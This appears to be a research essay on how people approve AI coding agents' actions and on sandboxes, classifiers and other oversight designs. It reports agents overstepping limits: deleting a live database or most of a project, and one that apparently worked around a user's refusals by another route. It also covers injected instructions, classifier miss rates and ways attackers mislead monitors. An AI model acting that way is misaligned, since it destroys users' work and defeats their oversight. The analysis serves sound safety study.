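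Better timing avoids part of the trade-off of filtering, because every warning still appears. But it works only for messages that can wait, such as a reminder to install an update. A browser can't hold back a warning about a dangerous page until the user has finished with the page, but it can limit when websites ask for permissions. Harbach (2024) notes that Firefox lets a site ask for notification permission only within five seconds of the user doing something on the page, on the assumption that the request is more likely to be relevant then.

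In prescribing, a pause between tasks may be too late to show an alert. Both the new system in Boston and the one at Bayview showed their alerts when the doctor signed a set of orders, which seems like a natural break, and clinicians accepted very few of them. Wright and colleagues suspect that doctors have by then put work into the order and are reluctant to undo it. In the earlier trial of a question about cancer patients' prognosis, clinicians flagged more patients when opening the chart than when closing it, which fits this explanation. An alert that appears as soon as the doctor selects a drug interrupts the task, but the drug is still easy to change at that point. No trial described here has compared the two moments for the same drug alert, so it is uncertain how much of the poor acceptance in Boston was due to timing.

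## What people do when AI agents ask for approval again and again

Developers approve nearly everything that coding agents ask to do. In a large experiment that planted a dangerous command among ordinary requests, about one in seven testers refused it, and an even smaller share did so late in long sessions. Habituation would produce such a decline. But most testers approved the command even when they had seen few earlier requests, so repetition within the session can't be the main reason they missed it.

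### What a request shows and how often it comes

With manual approval, Claude Code asks the developer before most shell commands and file changes, but it can read and search files without asking. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the developer can allow an action once or choose "Yes, don't ask again". The second answer holds until the end of the session for file changes, and permanently in that project for a shell command. The developer can also switch prompts off, and the agent will then ask only before a few extreme actions, such as deleting the developer's entire home folder.

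Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks less often because it does most of its work in a sandbox, an enclosed part of the computer that limits what it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex asks for approval to leave the sandbox, use the network or run a command outside a trusted set. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user. An automatic reviewer checked those 720 and refused seven. If it judged them correctly, about one request in 100 deserved a refusal.

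Anthropic reports that developers make dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day, and its study of how people use Claude Code found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At 50 requests a day, someone who works 240 days a year would answer 12,000, roughly twelve times the number of drug alerts that reached the median clinician in New York.

Many requests are also hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from Codex. The user had asked Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex wrote a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the file for both the old word and the new one. One option beneath the script was to allow it and never be asked again about the editing command it used. That command can change any file it is pointed at, so a user who chose this option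 to save time would also have allowed Codex to edit other files with it without asking.

### Approval rates and standing permissions

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests. By August the figure was 97%. As with drug alerts, the approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests were dangerous. If the proportion of dangerous requests in OpenAI's snapshot held for Claude Code, a perfect reviewer would approve about 99%. The rise is not good evidence that users became more careless, because the models, the users and the rules about when to ask all changed between March and August.

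Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole task, compared with 3% of requests to perform a single action, so they don't simply agree to whatever the agent puts in front of them. The gap could come from the repetition of action requests, but it could equally come from there being less in them to object to. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns what the developer wants, which the developer knows best, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for a better one. A shell command is usually just a means to an end. The finding therefore doesn't show that users would read action requests as carefully as plans if there were fewer of them.

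Many people have turned off some or all of the requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run at least some shell commands without asking. For 5% of users, the rule covered every command. For another 43%, it covered anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI. One person's settings permanently allowed Codex to launch a second copy of itself with no restrictions.

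A choice like this is one decision about many future requests, so it isn't habituation itself. Habituation may have led to it, if people noticed that they no longer read the requests and saw no point in keeping them. But someone working on a copy of a project, with nothing valuable on the machine, could sensibly make the same choice on the first day.

The standing permissions also make the 97% approval rate harder to explain. They remove requests that users were sure to approve, and the people who most dislike the prompts have switched them off. We would expect the remaining requests to be riskier and the people answering them to be more cautious, yet those people still refuse only 3% of requests.

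### One dangerous command among ordinary requests

Before making its automatic check the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested its classifier, the AI model that reviews actions when prompts are off, on the commands.

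Anthropic reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 commands and testers alone refused six. The rest of the table can be calculated from these two numbers.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' detection rate was therefore 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%), and the classifier's was 89%. Every planted command was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, but an earlier version of this one wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in Anthropic's tests from March. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

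The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those it blocked, so some commands seem to have been hard for both to detect. If every command had needed approval from both, the detection rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### Whether the decline comes from repetition

About 17% of testers refused the command when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% refused it after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group. If no group refused more than 17% of the time, the late group had at most about 300 testers, because a larger one would have pulled the overall refusal rate below 13.6%. Even if the late group had only 100 testers, the confidence interval for its refusal rate would run from about 2% to 11%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

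A difference between the testers is a more plausible explanation. Each tester saw only one planted danger, so the experiment compares people who met it early with others who met it late, rather than tracking how each person's attention fades. Someone who approves requests without reading them gets through more in an hour, and so is more likely to reach the fiftieth request before the danger appears.

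An invented example shows how far this could go. Suppose that careful testers refuse 20% of dangerous commands and careless ones 2%, and that nobody changes during the session. If careful testers make up five-sixths of the early group and one-sixth of the late group, the detection rates are

(5 × 20% + 1 × 2%) / 6 = 17%

(1 × 20% + 5 × 2%) / 6 = 5%

These match the results without any habituation. Sorting this strong seems unlikely, so I don't expect it to explain the whole decline, but it could easily explain part of it. Giving every tester the same number of requests and placing the dangerous one at random would remove the problem. Anthropic doesn't say whether it did this.

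The other explanations raised earlier, tiredness and a learned expectation that requests are harmless, remain possible too.

### Why most testers missed it from the start

Even if repetition caused the whole decline, preventing that decline would have raised the detection rate only to about 17%. In the app store experiment, by contrast, students began by refusing 87% of risky apps, but they had memorised four permissions to refuse. The testers had to notice the danger themselves, in a command that someone else had written.

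Some testers may not have recognised the dangerous command. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, which Willison quotes, calls them developers, so it is unclear how well they could read shell commands. A second group, told in advance to look for dangerous commands, would have shown how many could spot one when they tried. Other testers may have recognised the danger but not cared, because the files belonged to a test environment. That would be a deliberate override, and people might be more careful with their own work. The testers may also have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary jobs, so even the early group may not have been new to such requests.

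People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. In one version, 34 participants allowed or refused each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required.

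Participants also treated the seven differently. Only 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, while 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call hardly anyone would mind. Yan's requests described each action in plain language, the session was short, and participants had just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do. More than a third of the requests should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one such request in a whole session.

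Rarity alone could explain much of the gap. In the earlier model of a reviewer who tries to make as few mistakes as possible, the share of dangers caught is

Φ(d/2 − ln((1 − p)/p) / d)

where p is the base rate the reviewer expects, d is how well the reviewer can tell dangerous requests from safe ones, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The earlier example used a d of 3.29. Yan's participants, who refused 59.6% of the unwanted actions and 5.9% of the others, had a d of about 1.8. A reviewer with that skill who expects one dangerous request in 30 would catch 17%. If fifty harmless requests lowered the expected rate to one in 100, the same reviewer would catch 5%.

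The fit is partly luck, since the two studies tested different people on different tasks, and a reviewer with valuable files should not treat a wiped disk and a needless refusal as equally bad. Even so, it means the testers could have produced both of Anthropic's figures while reading every request with the same attention. Habituation is a reasonable explanation for the decline, but the experiment does not favour it over the possibility that the testers learned danger is rare.

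Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, and had a model rate the harm in each from 0 to 10. A score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check.

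This suggests that the artificial setting does not fully explain the testers' poor results. The evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The monitoring could also distort the comparison. If it flagged more harmless sessions in automatic mode, the harmful share in that mode would look smaller even if the check had prevented nothing.

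### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

Developers also review agents' work after it is finished. An agent submits a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, and a human reviewer approves it, asks for changes or just comments. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The reviews were made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such requests. Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and split them into ten equal groups.

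| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of reviewers' records to 36.8% in the second half, a smaller change than comparing the extremes suggests. It rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for the rest.

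Yu and colleagues think reflexive habituation under a growing workload best explains why reviewers approved more of the agents' pull requests. Reviewers probably did not become more lenient in general, because approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller either, so having less to check probably does not explain the increase.

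Approval may instead have risen because the agents' code improved. Developers updated the agents during 2025, and people who use an agent for months also learn which tasks to give it. Better code from agents would raise their approval rate without changing the rate for human code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents did improve.

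They argue that the 22% fall in comments counts against this, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. That doesn't follow, because a comment usually records a problem the reviewer found, so better code would attract fewer comments even from someone who read every line. Better code would also produce the strong link they found between approving more and commenting less. And a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent can sensibly spend less time checking its work.

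Two other checks also don't settle whether the reviewers or the agents changed. Yu and colleagues report that approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which suggests that the reviewers changed. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers who dealt with several agents became more lenient towards Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. This could be because the reviewers changed or because all three agents improved.

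The timing doesn't look much like textbook habituation, which is steepest at the start. Approval barely changed over the first four tenths (27.9%, 27.1%, 30.0% and 28.1%), and nearly all of the rise came later. The median wait for a response also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. A reflexive click should be quick, but most of that wait was probably time in a queue, and a longer queue would fit overload better than habituation.

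Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who delegate their work to agents gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. Review could also get worse over months for this reason, as a reviewer might read as closely as ever but find fewer faults. The article is a position paper that draws largely on research into other kinds of automation. Skill loss could not explain the testers' results, because skills surely don't fade within one session. It could explain some of the fall in comments, but only if the code still contained faults to find.

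### What developers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

Interviewees gave approval requests little attention for several different reasons. One had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". This could be habituation or a reasonable conclusion about similar requests. Others described being overloaded. One said there was no way to go through all the requests, and another approved them without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Some had come to trust the agent. In the survey, 31.8% said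 they watched the agent less closely once it had proved reliable.

Many also described being selective, with 76.6% looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. Someone who clicked automatically could not do this. But the strategy depends on noticing at a glance that a request is unusual, which people fail to do if their attention has faded. Salerno and colleagues think the third who admitted to growing less careful is probably an underestimate, which seems right because people seldom notice habituation in themselves. Their volunteers came from professional contacts and online forums, so they may also care more about permissions than most developers do.

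One interviewee distrusted the prompts because Codex seemed to work around refusals. The interviewee had refused several requests while Codex was fixing a fault, and after a while it stopped asking but carried on working, apparently by a route that needed no permission. Developers have less reason to read the next request if the agent may reach the same result another way. This problem has no close parallel in hospitals or browsers. A doctor who cancels an order, for example, knows that the patient will not get the drug from that order.

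### When agents damaged or leaked files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of them, someone had suffered harm. The others described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited.

Human review was a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request contained too little information for a sensible decision (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, so a developer who reads every such request carefully could still approve an attack.

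Neither group is direct evidence of habituation, because users either had prompts off and so had no request to overlook, or saw a request too uninformative for a closer look to help. Zhong and colleagues say that users switch prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. On this account, users are making a trade-off to avoid overload, perhaps a bad one. One person turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

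The reports can't show how common any of this is. People publish accounts of disasters, not of sessions that went well. Someone who lost files after approving a clear warning may also be too embarrassed to say so, or may not remember the warning, so habituation could have caused more of the damage than the reports suggest. The reports do show that many losses happened without anyone ignoring a readable request.

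### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an analysis of Claude Code by Anthropic. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that people don't simply stop paying attention to agents as they gain experience, because they would then intervene less.

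Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is the best evidence that some of the move away from prompts reflects earned trust and a different kind of supervision, because habituation to prompts wouldn't lead users to interrupt more.

These figures aren't evidence that experienced users supervise better, though. A new user can stop the agent by refusing a request, which may not count as an interruption. An agent that works for longer without asking also gives its user more to interrupt. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so most interruptions probably had little to do with danger. An interruption can also come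 too late to prevent harm. A developer who stops an agent partway through deleting colleagues' branches still has to recover the ones already deleted.

Automatic approval could also have risen without anyone's trust growing. People who dislike working with an agent probably give up long before their 750th session, which leaves the more trusting ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and that some users may therefore only have been adjusting it to suit their preferences as they got to know it. A developer who wanted fewer prompts from the beginning but took a few weeks to find the setting has not habituated to them or learned to trust the agent.

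## Which approval designs for AI agents the earlier evidence supports

The best-supported designs take most decisions away from the user, by limiting what the agent can access or by having software block dangerous actions. Showing people what an action would do probably helps too, though the main evidence is one small experiment. Nobody seems to have tested changing the look of approval requests. Such changes would probably achieve little, because most people miss the danger even when they have seen few requests.

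### The argument from analogy

The case for redesigning approval requests rests largely on an analogy with drug alerts and browser warnings:

1. Approval requests are frequent, look alike and are nearly always harmless.
2. In clinics and browsers, people stopped paying attention to prompts of this kind.
3. People will therefore stop paying attention to approval requests.
4. The remedies that worked in clinics and browsers should therefore work for approval requests.

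The first claim is well supported. A developer may answer 50 requests a day in the same box, and in OpenAI's snapshot about one request in 100 should have been refused. The claim about clinics and browsers is only partly true. Attention to security warnings fades with repetition, but the hospital studies don't establish that repetition made clinicians ignore drug alerts.

The prediction that users will habituate to approval requests is plausible, but these requests differ from older warnings in that each contains a new command. This should slow habituation, which is partly specific to the stimulus, but probably only a little. In the app store experiment, the permissions changed from app to app while the frame around them stayed the same, and adherence still fell from 87% to 55%.

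An action may also be dangerous because of something the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the full invoices into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong, whereas a drug-interaction alert names both of the drugs that are dangerous together.

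The danger may also be hidden in code that the command runs, as with the setup script mentioned earlier. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard clean-up command for which the request looks identical in two projects, although it removes only leftover files in one and the source code and its history in the other.

The analogy with drug alerts and security prompts is weakest when it is extended to AI agent approvals. A remedy for inattention can help only with dangers that an attentive reader would recognise, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted command even early in a session.

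General carelessness doesn't seem to explain why developers approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. They may be focusing on what they can judge best. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved without close review more often than others. This may mean that telling people about the dangers doesn't help much, but it could also be because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and have more requests to answer.

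### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox makes many approval requests unnecessary because the agent can do little damage outside it. Anthropic has reported that sandboxing cut these requests by 84% in its own use. That figure doesn't measure accidents, but there is good reason to expect fewer of them too, because an agent without a network connection can't upload a password file, whether or not anyone is paying attention. Number matching for logins also protects people who aren't paying attention.

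Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. People therefore tend to loosen the limits. For *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 16 let users set limits of this kind. They point out that the limits widen each time a user chooses "always allow", and that no product has a systematic way to narrow them again. They also cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database because its sandbox gave it write access to live systems during development work.

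A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it, which usually includes the project the agent is working on. Version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code, can undo much of the damage to the project, but only for files the developer has saved to it. Sandboxes are therefore better at preventing leaks and damage to shared systems than at preventing the loss of recent work.

### Letting software review each action

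In automatic review, a classifier decides whether to approve an action instead of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules first allow read-only actions, such as searching files, and edits inside the project that version control can reverse. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the user didn't ask for as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches on a shared server.

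The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, and the second analyses whatever the first flagged more slowly. In March 2026 the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

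False alarms do less harm here than in a hospital because they don't use up anyone's attention. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then at the March error rates the classifier would make about eight correct blocks and 40 false ones in every 10,000 actions, a positive predictive value of 17%. If those 48 warnings went to a person instead of the agent, that person would have good reason to distrust them.

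In the flagged sessions described earlier, serious unrequested harm was less common with automatic review than with manual approval (2.4% versus 6.3%). Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested, but users had chosen their own mode.

Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's models without any review, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result. The effect of review is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer.

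Automatic review has spread quickly. In their April survey, Wang and colleagues found no product in which software judged whether an action matched the user's intent, although Anthropic had described such a feature, auto mode, in March. By October, auto mode was already the default for most Claude Code users on individual and team plans, and Anthropic announced that month that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans.

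Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can mislead an agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it, and that no model can know what the user left unsaid. Both points are fair, but Wang and colleagues are comparing automatic review with an ideal human reviewer. A more realistic comparison is with Anthropic's testers, who refused far fewer of the planted commands than the classifier blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time to investigate, but much less so if the reviewer has already answered dozens of requests that day.

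Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To proceed, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This resembles the near-hard stop for warfarin in Philadelphia, where some patients waited days for treatment. The risk seems smaller here because the user can get past the block alone, and a delayed upload rarely hurts anyone.

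### Whether fewer requests make people less watchful

One objection to all of this is that people who rarely see dangerous requests may be less likely to recognise one, as the low-prevalence effect suggests. Whether that happens depends on which requests the software removes.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and software flags nine of the ten along with 20 safe ones. Suppose also that the person answering has the skill of Yan's participants, knows how common danger is among the requests that remain, and tries to make as few mistakes as possible. The earlier model of such a reviewer then gives these results:

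| Design | Requests the person answers | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person answers everything | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Person answers only flagged requests | 29 | 6 | 2 |
| Software blocks flagged actions, person answers the rest | 971 | 9 | 20 |
| Software blocks flagged actions and allows the rest | 0 | 9 | 20 |

The objection is correct when software blocks the obvious dangers and a person checks everything else. Only one of the 971 remaining requests is dangerous, and the person will almost certainly miss it, so checking them achieves almost nothing. But when the person sees only flagged requests, nearly a third are dangerous, and the same person catches about two-thirds of the dangerous ones.

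Even then, asking a person stops fewer dangerous actions than letting the software block on its own, but it allows 18 safe actions that the software would have blocked. That trade-off is worthwhile if a false block would stop important work, but not if a blocked agent can usually find another way. The model also overestimates the person's accuracy if, as is likely, the safe requests that software flags are the ones that look most dangerous.

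Yan's experiment suggests that real people may not become more watchful when a larger share of the requests they see is dangerous. For 44 participants, a model automatically allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the user's instructions. These participants approved 46.1% of the seven, compared with 40.3% among people who answered all 18 requests. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that removing harmless requests made people more careful. A session of 18 actions may have been too short for people answering every request to tire, or for the others to notice how often they should refuse.

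AI companies already have people review flagged activity by their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of agents' work a week, which it estimates at less than 0.01% of the agents' activity. Nobody has published a test of how many problems such reviewers catch.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

An agent can list its planned steps in ordinary language and ask for approval once, before it starts. The user then makes one decision instead of dozens, and makes it before anyone has put work into the task. The trial about cancer patients' prognosis suggests that an early decision may get more thought.

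Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but this doesn't show that they would notice a danger in one. The plan may also omit the danger. A developer would probably approve "delete old branches" without asking whether that included branches on the shared server. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. An approved plan therefore doesn't remove the need to check the agent's actions, though it could give an automatic reviewer a clearer record of what the user wanted.

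Making people think harder about a plan has not clearly helped. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI system had produced a plan and a draft, some with deliberate errors. Before judging the work, participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, about what would happen if a step changed, or about both, while a control group answered none.

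The group that considered the assumptions was the least likely to accept flawed work, but the difference was statistically significant only against the group that considered changed steps, not against the control group. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, that group's odds of judging the work correctly were less than half the control group's. Because these results conflict, the experiment gives designers little reason to add such questions. It also tested writing tasks, where a mistake is easier to see and undo than the deletion of a database.

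### Rules written in advance and predicted answers

Users could also decide once, in advance, what an agent may do. In a third version of Yan's experiment, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9 but gave less protection. Participants who set rules blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's instructions, compared with about 60% among people who answered every request. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, so "allow" rules were not the main reason. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

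It is unclear why they approved so many. Setting rules may have made them feel protected. People who chose "never" also saw no requests of that kind, so the more permissive participants answered them. This selection can't fully explain the result, because the 40% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan also recruited part of this group later, without random assignment. The "never" rules stopped 31 overreaching actions without asking anyone. A few firm prohibitions therefore look more useful than a long list of actions to ask about.

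Another proposal is to have software predict each user's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share in various situations. They then trained a system to predict the answers from a person's earlier choices and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when it was most confident, but those most confident predictions covered only 25.9% of requests.

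These figures are less impressive than they look. Participants had agreed to share the data in 69% of the cases, so a program that approved every request would have been right just as often. The test also covered only "always" and "never" answers, which are probably the easiest to predict. And the system wrongly predicted permission for 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, which is the more serious kind of mistake.

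Training a program to predict approvals from users' real decisions could make this worse, as with an alert filter trained on doctors' overrides. Salerno and colleagues warn that developers may repeatedly approve actions because they are tired or rushing to deliver something, rather than because they want them. If users approve 97% of requests, a program that always predicts "yes" will be 97% accurate but won't stop any actions.

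### Showing what an action would do

Requests could also include the information people need to judge an action. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four designs. Each volunteer answered 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of them malicious. The first design gave only a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. The fourth presented the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a statement of the action's consequence. In the invoice example, the statement was that the attachment came from the full invoices and that approval would send it to the auditor.

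| Design | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from summarising it is uncertain. After adjustment, the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The summary seemed quicker to read than the log. For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either design.

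The summary also took twice as long to read as the short description. If one request in 100 is dangerous and the percentages hold, the summary would prevent one more unsafe approval in about every 325 requests, but people would spend an extra hour and a half reading and wrongly refuse about 19 more safe requests. That would be worthwhile to protect a company's database but not a scratch file. The percentages probably wouldn't hold in practice, because real requests are rarely dangerous and 12 decisions are too few for habituation to develop. People might stop reading the summary after seeing it a few hundred times, as they might with any prompt that has a fixed layout.

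The same information prevented more harm when software acted on it directly. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file came from and let it block actions without asking anyone. With one of the two agents they tested, unsafe actions went ahead in 43.3% of malicious runs without blocking and 5.0% with it. The agent completed 104 of 120 harmless tasks without blocking and 100 with it. These were simulated attacks, and the monitor had a complete record of events, which real systems may lack. But if software can work out the consequences of an action reliably enough to display them, it can often make the decision too. People may then be most useful where the record is incomplete and the software can't work out the consequences.

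*Shall We Approve?* describes Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper copies the agent's workspace, runs the command in the copy without a network connection, and records what changed. A language model then compares the changes with what the user asked for. If the model rejects the command, the workspace returns to its earlier state. On a set of tasks with built-in dangers, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% for six other systems.

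A second test used pairs of tasks in which the request and the command were identical but only one of the pair did damage. Without the report of observed changes, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With it, the model blocked only 1.0% of them and still stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous versions. Without the report, the model was strict but could not tell the two versions apart, and a person who reads only the command can't either. Nobody seems to have tested whether people make better decisions with a report like Caper's. Salerno and colleagues suggest the simpler step of stating in the request whether the action can be undone.

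### Changing looks, forced steps and planted dangers

Varying the look of warnings helped in the app store experiment, but no published trial seems to have tried it with approval requests. The students in that experiment could recognise a risky permission when they looked at it. A developer who notices a jiggling red box around an unfamiliar script still has to understand the script. The approach would also be tiresome for a developer who sees 50 requests a day.

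*Are You Sure?* (2026) reports a partial test of forced responses, in which 303 people worked with simulated AI assistants that an attacker had secretly manipulated. Among participants who saw a general notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything wrong, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a small reminder beside every answer and 25.0% of those who had to acknowledge an alert that interrupted them when the assistant produced something suspicious. The alert helped most where checking was easy. It raised the share who noticed from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in a travel task.

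These results are tentative, partly because the paper reports group sizes of about 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. The alerts also appeared only when something was wrong, so participants saw no false alarms that might have led them to distrust the alerts. Even so, three-quarters of the people who had to acknowledge an alert noticed nothing. Many who missed the attack said afterwards that they trusted the system more, and some gave the alerts as the reason.

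*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that reviewers predict how a change might fail before they see the test results, or give a reason tied to evidence before they accept a risky change. It also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text, much as the doctors in Sapporo chose "others" from the list of reasons. The dialog experiments suggest requiring reviewers to type something that changes each time, such as the name of the server that the command will affect. This takes several seconds, so it would suit only the few requests that software can't decide and whose effects nobody can undo.

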